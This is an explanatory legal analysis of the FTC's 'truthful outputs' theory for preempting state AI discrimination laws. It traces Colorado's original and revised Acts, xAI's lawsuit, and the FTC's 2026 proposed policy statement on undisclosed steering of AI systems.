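# The FTC's "truthful outputs" theory for preempting state algorithmic-discrimination laws

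## December 2025: the executive order and the theory behind it

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The order's only example was a Colorado statute against discrimination by automated systems. Supporters of the order argue that such a statute pushes companies to deceive their customers, which federal law forbids. Critics reply that the Colorado statute doesn't require anyone to say anything false, and that the federal ban on deception leaves states free to write their own consumer laws.

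### Deception, preemption and disparate impact

Congress created the FTC in 1914. The agency writes rules for business, decides some cases in-house, and sues companies in federal court. It bases much of its consumer protection work on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce".

The Act does not define "deceptive". In a policy statement addressed to Congress, the FTC (1983) drew a three-part test from its past cases, and the agency still uses it. There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. Bait and switch, one of the practices the FTC lists, meets all three parts. A shop advertises a cheap television it does not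 intend to sell, then pushes customers towards a more expensive one. The advertisement misleads, a reasonable shopper would believe the advertised price, and the price is why the shopper came.

Under the 1983 statement, the FTC need not find that a practice actually fooled anyone, only that it is likely to mislead. A seller can also mislead without saying anything false, because the FTC treats the sale itself as an implied claim that the product will do what people buy it for. On that reasoning, a company that sells a tool for answering questions or scoring job applicants may be making a claim about the tool's accuracy even if its advertising never mentions accuracy. Clear disclosure can prevent deception, though the FTC warned that fine print and pro forma disclaimers may not.

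The other half of the dispute concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law, but courts first have to decide whether Congress meant to displace the states or whether the two laws conflict. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. In field preemption, Congress has regulated an area so thoroughly that courts infer it left the states no room, even for laws that agree with the federal ones. Conflict preemption covers the remaining cases, where federal and state law are incompatible. It is called impossibility preemption when nobody can obey both laws, as when a federal law requires a warning label and a state law bans it, and obstacle preemption when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

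The theory behind the order is conflict preemption. An argument for field preemption would have little support, because Congress designed the FTC Act to coexist with state consumer-protection statutes, known as little FTC Acts, as Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out the week after the signing.

In discrimination law, disparate impact means that a rule or tool that is neutral on its face produces worse results for a protected group, whatever the intent. For example, a minimum height for a job excludes more women than men. Not every such gap is illegal, and in US employment law, for instance, an employer can defend a rule that the job really needs. A hiring model can produce the same kind of gap without data on applicants' sex if it uses other facts that are correlated with sex. Earlier in 2025, Trump had ordered federal agencies to end or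 play down enforcement of disparate-impact liability, as the law firm Baker Botts noted in a client update, so Colorado was extending the doctrine to AI while the federal government was retreating from it.

### What Colorado required

Governor Jared Polis approved the original Colorado Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), on 17 May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about people in education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. By algorithmic discrimination the Act meant "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that came from using an AI system and put people at a disadvantage because of age, race, sex, disability, religion or another protected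 characteristic.

The word "impact" in the definition brought disparate impact into the law, but the word "unlawful" limits its reach. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the research organisation LawAI, Charlie Bullock (2025) reads "unlawful" as restricting the definition to discrimination that another valid law already prohibits.

Developers, the companies that build or substantially modify such systems, had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination from a system's "intended and contracted uses". They also had to give their business customers documentation, including summaries of the training data, a description of the system's known limitations, and an explanation of how they had tested it for discrimination and addressed any they found. A developer that learned its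 system had probably caused algorithmic discrimination had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and the system's known users.

Deployers, the employers, lenders, landlords and others who use the systems, owed the same reasonable care and had to run a risk-management programme. They also had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data and performance metrics, any foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce that risk. Before a decision, a deployer had to tell the person affected that an AI system would make it or weigh heavily in it. If the decision went against that person, the deployer had to give the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Small deployers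 could be exempt from some of this paperwork.

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. A company that met its requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption. The legislature also added violations of the Act to Colorado's own list of deceptive trade practices, so both sides in the later dispute present themselves as protecting consumers from deception.

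The Act did not prescribe any output, quota or permitted gap between groups. Pressure to change a model's outputs would have come indirectly, from the duty to reduce risk. The Act also mostly did not apply to chatbots. It exempted systems that answer questions in natural language if the operator had a use policy against discriminatory or harmful content and the system was not a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

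None of these duties had taken effect when Trump signed the order. Colorado had postponed their start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and in May 2026 Polis signed a replacement law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### What Trump ordered

Trump opens the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Executive Order 14365 (90 Fed. Reg. 58499), with several complaints about state AI laws. He writes that fifty different regimes burden companies, especially start-ups, that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that states increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models". His example of the last is Colorado's law, which he writes "may even force AI models to produce false results" because companies would try to avoid any "differential treatment or impact" on a protected group. The quoted phrase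 comes from the Colorado law, but Trump omits the word before it, "unlawful". He gives no example of a false result, and there could hardly have been one because the law was not yet in force.

Section 7 gave the FTC's chairman 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to consult the President's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto and issue a policy statement on how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models. The statement "must explain the circumstances under which" the deception ban preempts state laws that require alterations to truthful outputs. This wording presupposes that such circumstances exist. A White House fact sheet released the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leaves the question more open. It describes the FTC's job as including "determining whether" laws that force companies to embed DEI (diversity,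 equity and inclusion) in their models cause those companies to violate the FTC Act. The chairman missed the deadline, and the FTC released a proposed statement only on 1 July 2026.

The order also set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money and possibly other grants. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard. It also called for a legislative proposal to preempt conflicting state laws.

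None of this repealed any part of Colorado law. An executive order instructs federal officials, and a President generally cannot preempt state law by issuing one, as Bullock explains. A policy statement is non-binding guidance on how an agency reads its powers. According to Zweifel-Keegan at the IAPP, the administration seems to have intended the FTC only to describe a preemptive effect that the FTC Act already has. The theory therefore works only if Section 5 itself, as Congress wrote it, preempts state law.

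It was also unusual for a President to dictate a policy outcome to the FTC. The commission typically has five members, two of them from the opposing party, but Trump had dismissed both Democrats in March 2025 (BBC, *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the commissioners' statutory protection against removal by six votes to three, so a President can now remove them at will, including for refusing a directive, but the agency still has only the powers Congress has delegated to it (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

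### Accuracy against ideology

David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", was the adviser the FTC chairman had to consult. He also did the most to explain the order in public. In a post on X shortly before the signing, Sacks called laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling". Tech Policy Press quoted him as saying that AI models "should strive for the truth and be ideologically unbiased". The conservative outlet MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported that his example was "black George Washington", a reference to a version of Google's Gemini that had drawn historical figures as ethnically diverse.

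After the signing, Sacks called Colorado's law "probably the most excessive" of the state measures (Insurance Journal, 2025). He made his argument most fully in a television interview that month, summarised in Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*. Sacks said that an AI model is illegal in Colorado if it creates a disparate impact on a protected group, and that the developer is liable along with the business that makes the decision. Because developers cannot know all the ways customers will use a model, he argued, they would have to add a "DEI layer" to prevent such impacts.

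Sacks was right that the Act reached developers as well as the businesses making the decisions, but the rest of the description was broader than the statute. A disparate impact put a company in breach only if the impact was unlawful and the company had failed to take reasonable care. Developers had to foresee the risks of intended and contracted uses, not of every use. Sacks's worry about a "DEI layer" is better read as a prediction of how cautious companies would behave than as a report of what the Act said. In the interview, as Fox Business reported it, Sacks's legal objection was based on the First Amendment, and consumer deception did not come up.

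Trump had already contrasted accuracy with ideology five months earlier, in the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order he signed on 23 July 2025 about the language models that federal agencies buy. Trump wrote that DEI "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes" and that in AI it includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex. His leading example was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order required agencies to buy only models that answer factual questions truthfully and are ideologically neutral.

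The July order was milder than its title suggested, though. It allowed a developer to build in an ideological judgement if the user had asked for it or could readily see it, and vendors could comply through disclosure, for instance by revealing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model). Trump also wrote that federal officials should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work when companies sell them on the private market. The July order set terms for the government's own purchases, whereas the December order tied the same contrast between truth and ideology to a statute that binds nearly every company selling to the public.

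### The argument in five steps

The order gives the theory only in brief. The fuller version below also draws on the fact sheet and Sacks's remarks.

1. A model's output, before anyone adjusts it to avoid discrimination, is truthful. (Factual.)
2. A state law against algorithmic discrimination makes the company alter that output. (Partly legal, partly factual.)
3. The altered output misleads consumers about something that matters to them. (Factual, though the deception test sets the standard.)
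4. Section 5 forbids a company to mislead consumers in this way. (Legal.)
5. The company therefore cannot obey both laws, and the state law gives way. (Legal.)

Premise 1 means different things for different systems. Anyone can check a picture of George Washington against the historical record. A credit score is a prediction about a borrower, and the closest check on its truth is how often people with that score repay. The order applies "truthful outputs" to both kinds of system without defining the phrase.

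A company might alter a model's outputs because the statute requires it or because its lawyers think that is the safest way to comply, so Premise 2 is mixed. Companies do make alterations of roughly this sort. *Developments in the Law*, a *Harvard Law Review* survey of bills on AI discrimination, describes how Meta agreed to add a second algorithm, the Variance Reduction System, to its advertising tool. The system rebalanced the tool's results so that the audience for an advertisement looked more like the whole population that ought to be eligible to see it.

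Assessing premise 3 would require knowing what users expect of a given product, what the company has told them, and who the consumer is. The consumer is fairly easy to identify for a chatbot, but harder for a system that ranks loan applications, because the lender buys the system and relies on its output, while Colorado wanted to protect the applicants.

If premise 3 holds in full, it establishes most of premise 4, since a misled reasonable consumer and a material point are two of the three parts of the deception test. The remaining question is whether Section 5 covers a model's output, or the sale of an adjusted model, as a representation or practice. The answer matters to companies as well as to states. As the IAPP article notes, the FTC could bring a case against a company over deceptive outputs even where a state law had mandated them. Premises 3 and 4 also don't depend on a state having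 asked for the alteration, so a developer who made it voluntarily would have the same problem.

Premise 5 introduces preemption, and the impossibility version of the argument depends on the word "require" in Section 7 of the order. If a state law only encourages an alteration, or if a company can make the alteration and tell its customers so, the company may still be able to obey both laws. Supporters of the theory could instead argue obstacle preemption, which would mean claiming that the state law frustrates the purpose of the federal one, but they would then have to show what Congress's purpose was. Bullock, who doubts that the argument would survive in court, found no earlier case in which the FTC had used the deception ban to preempt a state civil-rights or consumer-protection law.

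The agency had previously invoked Section 5 against algorithmic bias. During the Biden administration, Bullock notes, it published guidance under which selling or using "racially biased algorithms" would itself be an unfair or deceptive practice.

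## 2026: Colorado's law is challenged in court and rewritten

Colorado's own leaders had doubts about the original Act well before Trump singled it out, and xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) recounts them. Polis signed the Act in 2024 "with reservations", objecting that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. Phil Weiser, the state attorney general who would have to enforce it, called it "really problematic" in August 2025. Polis convened a working group that October, and on 17 March 2026 the group released a draft bill that dropped the duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination. No legislator had introduced the draft when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April. The lawsuit may have sped up a rewrite that the working group had already proposed.

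### xAI's six claims

xAI makes the chatbot Grok and also sells it to businesses, some of which use it to help make decisions in health care and finance. The company asked the court to declare the original Act unconstitutional and to stop Weiser from enforcing it against xAI. Its complaint has six counts.

Two of xAI's claims rely on the First Amendment. The company argued that its choices in building Grok are expression, and that the duty of reasonable care would force it to change those choices, depriving users of output Grok would otherwise have produced. It also argued that requiring it to publish how it tests for and reduces discrimination is compelled speech.

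Two more counts concern interstate commerce. The Act protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so xAI said it could be liable if a clinic in another state used Grok in a medical decision about a visitor from Colorado. xAI also argued that the Act's burden on national commerce far outweighed any local benefit. In the fifth count, it argued that the Act was vague because the legislature had not explained terms such as "reasonable care" and "historical discrimination".

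The last count, equal protection, concerns the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which exempted systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that Colorado was approving one kind of racial preference while penalising others, and was offering a safe harbour to any developer that built the approved kind into its model. The safe-harbour claim stretches the text, because the exemption referred only to expanding the pool of people who apply for something such as a loan, which is different from changing who gets one.

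xAI did not bring a claim under the FTC Act, and it did not argue that any federal statute preempts Colorado's law. It quoted the order's line about "false results" only as background. The omission says little about whether the FTC theory is sound, since the FTC had not yet published its statement, but it does mean that xAI's complaint did not put the theory before the court.

The complaint does bear on the theory's factual premises, though, supporting them in some ways and weakening them in others. xAI wrote that the Act would force it to alter, dilute or withhold "statistically accurate explanations", which is close to the order's claim about truthful outputs. xAI also said that every way of meeting the duty of care involves changing a model's training data, architecture or fine-tuning (the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks). One published technique it cited pairs "he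 worked as an engineer" in the training data with "she worked as an engineer".

But to win First Amendment protection, xAI also had to show how much judgement goes into any model. It gave the example of a developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets and trains a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, not Nikola Jokić, as the best basketball player. It concluded that developers make "important value judgments at every stage". If that is right, a model has no neutral, original output for a state law to alter. A developer can still aim for accuracy, as xAI says it does, and anyone can check many of a model's factual answers. But it is harder to argue that an output is truthful simply because nobody has adjusted it to avoid discrimination.

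### The Justice Department's different argument

On 24 April the Justice Department moved to intervene (join the case as a party) on xAI's side. It had never before intervened in a challenge to a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

In its announcement, the Justice Department alleged that Colorado was violating the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause by making AI companies prevent unintentional disparate impact based on characteristics like race and sex, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". This claim overlaps with xAI's sixth count but is quite different from the theory Trump had told the FTC to develop, because it does not depend on whether a model's outputs are true or whether anyone is deceived. It would apply equally to a law that made an inaccurate model more accurate by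 favouring one race over another.

### The order suspending enforcement

Almost immediately, xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend the case, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on 27 April. Chung did not rule on whether the Act was constitutional. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) justifies the pause on the grounds that it would spare the parties the cost of litigation and would not harm anyone outside the case.

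The order bars Weiser from starting an investigation or enforcement action over violations that occur no later than 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the lawsuit continues. This applies to violations of the original Act and of any law replacing or amending it "enacted during this legislative session". xAI has not yet filed the motion. It must do so within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to implement the law, and it may amend its complaint at the same time.

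The order applies based on the date of the violation, not the date the attorney general acts. Read literally, it therefore gives companies an amnesty, not just a delay. If a lender failed to send a required notice in January 2027 and the court ruled in March, the attorney general could not penalise the January failure after the ruling. The wording does not limit this protection to xAI.

Polis signed the revised Colorado Act on 14 May, according to Holland & Knight. The legislature had passed the bill during the legislative session, and the parties had plainly planned for a replacement, though a very literal reader might say that the new law was not "enacted during" the session because Polis signed it just after the session ended.

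### What the rewrite removed

The revised Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. The Act applies to nearly the same fields as before but no longer includes legal services. Most health-care providers and insurers have separate rules.

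The Act does not cover advertising, search or content moderation. It also does not cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its use policy forbids using its content in such decisions. The Act would therefore not cover the pictures of George Washington that Sacks complained about or an advertising tool like Meta's.

The new law drops the definition of algorithmic discrimination, along with the phrase "differential treatment or impact", which Trump had quoted, and the diversity exemption that xAI and the Justice Department had attacked. xAI and the department would have to revise their equal protection arguments to use them against the new law. xAI's objections to compelled disclosure and to regulation across state lines could carry over more easily.

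| Subject | Original Colorado Act | Revised Colorado Act | What the revised Act demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, for developers and deployers | None | Nothing |
| Assessments | Risk-management programme and yearly impact assessment | None, and no bias audit | Nothing |
| Reports to the attorney general | Developer reports discrimination within 90 days | None | Nothing |
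| Developer's documents | Uses, training data, limitations, and testing for discrimination | Uses, categories of training data, limitations, instructions for monitoring and human review, notice of material updates | Disclosure |
| Notice before a decision | Notice to the person affected | Notice to the person affected; a prominent public notice is enough | Disclosure |
| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons | Within 30 days, a plain account of the decision and the system's role, with a way to ask for more | Explanation |
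| Correction | Wrong personal data | Wrong personal data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" | Correction of inputs |
| Human review | Appeal, with human review where technically feasible | Human review and reconsideration where commercially reasonable | Possible change to the decision |

Developers and deployers must also keep records for at least three years. A deployer's records may include "documentation of material mitigation changes", so the legislature evidently expected some companies to keep adjusting their systems, though it did not require them to.

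None of the duties in the table requires a company to alter a model's output. The right to correct data comes closest in practice, because correcting an income figure, for example, may change a credit score if the lender runs the model again. But the correction makes the output more accurate, and the Act expressly excludes any right to have a score or prediction corrected.

Human review can change the result for the person concerned. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must look at the available relevant evidence, and must not "default to the system output". An employer could comply by hiring a candidate despite a low score, without changing the score. To apply the "truthful outputs" theory to this duty, its supporters would have to treat a human decision as the model's output.

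### Who answers for discrimination

The theory is easier to apply to another provision of the revised Act, section 6-1-1707, which says that a developer or deployer "may be held liable" under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws for a decision that a covered system materially influenced. Fault is to be divided according to each company's share of responsibility. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. This limit addresses much of Sacks's complaint that developers cannot foresee every use of their models.

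A contract is void if it requires one company to cover the other's liability for the other's own discrimination, although either company may buy insurance. Complying with the notice and review duties is not a defence to a discrimination claim.

It is debatable how much of this is new. The legislature wrote that the Act creates no new private right to sue, and the claims arise under older civil-rights statutes. But the section also refers to "liability under this section", which suggests it may do more than point to other laws. The section could make a real difference to a software company that doubted whether statutes aimed at employers and landlords applied to it.

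Such a company might well adjust its model to reduce the risk of being sued, but it would be responding to liability for unlawful discrimination, not following an instruction about outputs. It could also respond in other ways, such as by narrowing the uses it sells the model for. The second premise of the federal theory, that state law makes companies alter their outputs, was partly a prediction under the original Act and is almost entirely one under the revised Act. The FTC nonetheless wrote in July that the revised law raises "many of the same concerns".

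### Enforcement and penalties

Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on documents, records, notices, correction and review. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible. The attorney general may skip that step if the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly.

The revised Act, like the original, makes a violation a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. It sets no penalty itself, but xAI put the penalty under the consumer protection statute at $20,000 per violation. Discrimination claims follow the procedures and remedies of the civil-rights laws they are brought under. The April order does not mention those laws, so it does not affect private discrimination suits. Weiser's promise not to enforce therefore covers the disclosure duties, which do not affect outputs,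 but private plaintiffs can still sue for discrimination, which is the liability most likely to make a developer change a model.

### From draft rules to January 2027

The legislature told the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what companies must disclose after an adverse outcome and how the rights to correction and human review work. Weiser's office filed a draft on 11 August 2026 and planned to circulate a revised version by 23 September, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set the public hearing for 26 October.

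The August draft rules would add work for companies but would not obviously move the law back towards regulating outputs. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), they would extend obligations to "midstream developers" and set detailed standards for when a system materially influences a decision, what an explanation must contain and what counts as meaningful human review. The rules would take effect on the same day as the Act, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026).

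The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made on or after that date. Another firm, Davis Polk, describes the start date as conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, but the statute contains no such condition.

The lawsuit was still ongoing on 1 June, according to *xAI v. Weiser*, Gibson's (2026) case summary for the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Under the April order, the attorney general could penalise violations from 1 January only if the court ruled on xAI's motion by 17 December. If Colorado adopted its final rules on the last permitted day, xAI would have until 29 January to file that motion. Unless the court moves quickly or changes the order, companies will probably begin 2027 with duties that the attorney general cannot yet enforce. If xAI won its injunction, the attorney general would be barred from enforcing the law for longer,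 at least against xAI.

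## July 2026: the FTC's argument that steering an AI system deceives consumers

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, missed Trump's deadline of 11 March 2026 for the policy statement. Some web pages, including AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026*, wrongly report that the FTC issued a statement that day. The agency released only a proposed version, on 1 July, after its commissioners approved it 2–0. The Federal Register published the proposal on 7 July as *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

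In its press release, the FTC (2026) quoted Ferguson as wanting to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The public had until 31 July to respond, and the FTC received more than 300 comments.

The order had called for an explanation of when federal law displaces state law. The FTC spends most of its nine pages on a preliminary question, whether a company deceives its customers by steering an AI system, which means designing it to pursue aims other than those users request or reasonably expect.

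### Marketing, trust and the hidden aim

The FTC's argument starts with the claim that AI companies have "explicitly and implicitly" promised the best output they can reasonably achieve, according to *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The advertising examples in PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) include Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC also finds an implied promise in the product itself, because people buy AI systems to solve problems.

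The FTC then argues that consumers have come to trust these systems on education, health, money and relationships. It writes that they accept outputs without further fact-checking "over 90% of the time". PPC Land traces the number to a *Forbes* column about Anthropic research, but describes it as a share of users rather than a share of the time, which would be a more striking finding. Someone who checks only the answers that matter could easily leave nine in ten unchecked. Either way, the figure is weak evidence of what people believe about a developer's aims, and an employer buying a hiring tool may behave differently from someone asking a chatbot for advice.

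The FTC argues that a company breaks its promise when it builds a system to pursue some other aim without disclosing it. The FTC's example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort its answer to a factual question "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm blog post, lists public pressure and fear of liability under state law as other possible motives.

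Finally, the FTC argues that wanting to comply with state law does not excuse deception. None of the three parts of the deception test concerns motive, so this step is well supported. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital-rights groups that want the FTC to withdraw the proposal, accept that complying with state law is no defence to breaking federal law.

The theory is new in claiming that a design choice can create the deception. The FTC's earlier AI cases concerned specific claims about products, such as DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. In a partly supportive comment published by TechFreedom, a technology think tank, Sayyed (2026) cites such cases to show that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. Public Knowledge and its co-authors cite them against the FTC, arguing that each company could comply by dropping a false claim,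 whereas the proposal would turn a general promise of helpfulness into a specification for how to build the product.

There is less disagreement when a vendor makes a specific promise. A vendor that advertises a ranking by predicted job performance but delivers a different one has misdescribed its product in the ordinary sense.

### Errors, unlawful content and disclosure

The FTC exempts hallucinations, the false answers that models give because of technical limits. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), a post by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that a company could still deceive people about how often its model hallucinates, but the hallucination alone does not violate Section 5. The FTC is targeting deliberate design choices. Hallucinations are not entirely separate from those choices, since how often a model makes things up depends partly on what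 its developer rewarded in training.

In a footnote, the FTC accepts that reasonable consumers do not count on a chatbot to produce material that the First Amendment clearly leaves unprotected, so one that refuses to write a criminal threat does not deceive them.

Developers also block much lawful material. OpenAI's published rules, for instance, bar ChatGPT from responding with erotica or gore. PPC Land notes that the FTC does not define where routine safety training ends and forbidden steering begins, and the FTC concedes that the "exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

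A company can avoid liability by telling people what it has done, but the notice has to be prominent and stay visible. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is a single notice that later marketing obscures. The further a system departs from what users would expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. In Arnold & Porter's reading, the notice may also have to reach people on whom a company uses the system, such as employees.

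So the offence is hiding the change. A developer may put fairness, or any other goal, ahead of accuracy if its customers know. Steptoe sees disclosure as a way to comply with both the FTC Act and Colorado's law, though the FTC gives little guidance on how to word it. Arnold & Porter's lawyers ask whether a company could simply state that its outputs comply with applicable law, including anti-discrimination law, but find no clear answer.

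### Why the FTC still objects to Colorado's law

The FTC acknowledges in a footnote that Colorado "materially revised" its Act. The agency's remaining objection is to section 6-1-1707, which covers liability for discrimination. The FTC says a developer might "suppress accuracy and interpose other objectives, such as so-called 'equity,'" to avoid that liability, and then conceal the new objectives to hide the loss of accuracy.

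The FTC predicts both that developers will adjust their models and that they will keep the adjustments secret. Some may well adjust their models, but it is less clear why they would hide it. The FTC reasons that few companies want to advertise a less accurate product. But the revised Act's duties to document limitations and report material updates make complete silence harder. Some risk of deception remains, because a vague line about "fairness improvements" might satisfy Colorado without satisfying the FTC.

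The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other organisations, objects that the FTC cites no documented case of a consumer deceived by a company's attempt to comply with civil-rights or AI law. The lack of examples proves little about Colorado's Act, which has yet to take effect. It is stronger evidence about older employment, housing and credit laws, which have for years given companies a reason to adjust their scoring tools.

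### An illustrative hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses a tool to screen 100 applicants from each of two groups, and the tool recommends 60 from the first group and 30 from the second. The developer then changes the model, perhaps by dropping a factor such as gaps in employment, and the second figure rises to 48. Colorado does not require this or any other ratio between groups.

Whether the new output is less accurate depends on how many people in the second group would do the job well. For simplicity, this example assumes that the tool is always right about the first group and that everyone it originally recommended from the second group would do well.

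| Assumption about the second group | Would do the job well | Original tool is right about | Changed tool is right about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data were sound | 30 of 100 | 200 of 200 applicants | 182 of 200 |
| Past bias hid 18 good candidates, and the change finds them | 48 of 100 | 182 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Past bias hid 18 good candidates, but the change adds 18 rejected applicants at random | 48 of 100 | 182 of 200 | About 173 of 200 |

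If the data are sound, the FTC is right that the change reduces accuracy, because all 18 extra recommendations are mistakes. If managers unfairly marked down the second group in the training records, the same change can remove 18 errors. The third row shows that even when the data are biased, a crude correction can make the tool worse. The change improves accuracy only if more than half of the 18 added candidates would do the job well, and the two selection rates cannot show whether they would.

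The employer may never find out, since it sees the later performance only of the people it hires. It also matters what the tool was predicting, because a model can predict past managers' ratings very accurately and still be poor at finding good workers.

Deception is a separate question that depends on what the developer told the employer. The FTC's case is strongest if the developer advertised "candidates ranked by predicted performance", the data were sound, and the developer made the adjustment without telling anyone. The employer would then be getting worse recommendations than it paid for, and would probably have wanted to know. If each shortlist carried a clear note about the adjustment, the FTC's disclosure rule would protect the developer. If the employer had asked for the adjustment, the developer would be following its customer's objective, so there would be no steering.

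If the data is biased and the developer successfully corrects for it, the developer delivers more of what it advertised. It might still have a duty to mention such a large change, but it is hard to see how the advertisement misled the employer.

The applicants bought nothing and may never see a score, but they could still count as consumers. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, points out in its comment that the FTC has long read "consumer" to include workers and others subject to a practice. But changing the tool does not by itself deceive an applicant. Someone would have to mislead them, for instance by saying that the tool ranked everyone solely on predicted performance.

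### Do warnings about errors settle the matter?

Free-market groups as well as civil-rights groups opposed the proposal. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state laws, but doubts that consumers expect what the FTC thinks they expect. It cites OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and warnings in the terms or policies of Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Gab AI and xAI that outputs may be wrong. ICLE argues that these specific warnings outweigh broad slogans, and that a court might treat "truth-seeking AI companion" as puffery, a boast that no reasonable buyer relies on.

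The FTC's exemption for hallucinations gives it a good reply. A developer that warns users its system makes mistakes has not disclosed that it gave the system another aim, just as a taxi driver who admits to sometimes getting lost has not disclosed a commission for driving past a particular shop.

The harder problem for the FTC is its lack of evidence. Public Knowledge and its co-authors note that the agency cites no survey or complaint data on what consumers believe, though it expects companies to substantiate their claims. They add that the slogans it quotes, "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure," suggest different priorities. The Lawyers' Committee cites polls in which many Americans say they distrust AI. That evidence is also indirect, because people can doubt a chatbot's competence without suspecting that its developer has slanted it.

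America First Legal, a conservative legal group, urged the FTC to adopt the statement. The case for adoption is strongest when customers cannot see what a developer has done. ICLE argues that competition will discipline companies whose models give bad answers, citing how quickly Google revised its image generator after public criticism. Users could see those pictures, but an employer looking at a list of scores can't tell that the developer has changed how the tool ranks people, so it is unlikely to switch to a better product. This reasoning doesn't depend on any view about diversity, since it would also apply to a developer that secretly favoured graduates of one university.

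### Accurate by what measure?

Public Knowledge and its co-authors argue that the FTC treats very different systems as one kind of instrument. Accuracy is easy to define for a medical classifier with known diagnoses to check against, but it gets "fuzzier" for a tool that evaluates job applications. They call the concept incoherent for a large language model as a whole, because most requests have no single correct answer.

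Like xAI in its complaint, they reject the idea of an unaltered model, but they base their objection on how training works. A language model that has only learned statistical patterns in text is not very useful, so developers train it further to answer questions, take turns and prefer some responses to others, often using ratings from people. The law firm ZwillGen makes a similar objection in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), arguing that the FTC misunderstands both how companies build AI and what "accurate" means.

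These objections undermine the order's phrase "truthful outputs", but they are weaker against a narrower version of the FTC's theory. The groups accept that individual facts in a model's answer can be right or wrong, and a developer that secretly trained a model to give a wrong date would struggle to defend itself with arguments from the philosophy of language. The FTC also doesn't need a neutral baseline if it can show that a company promised one objective and pursued another.

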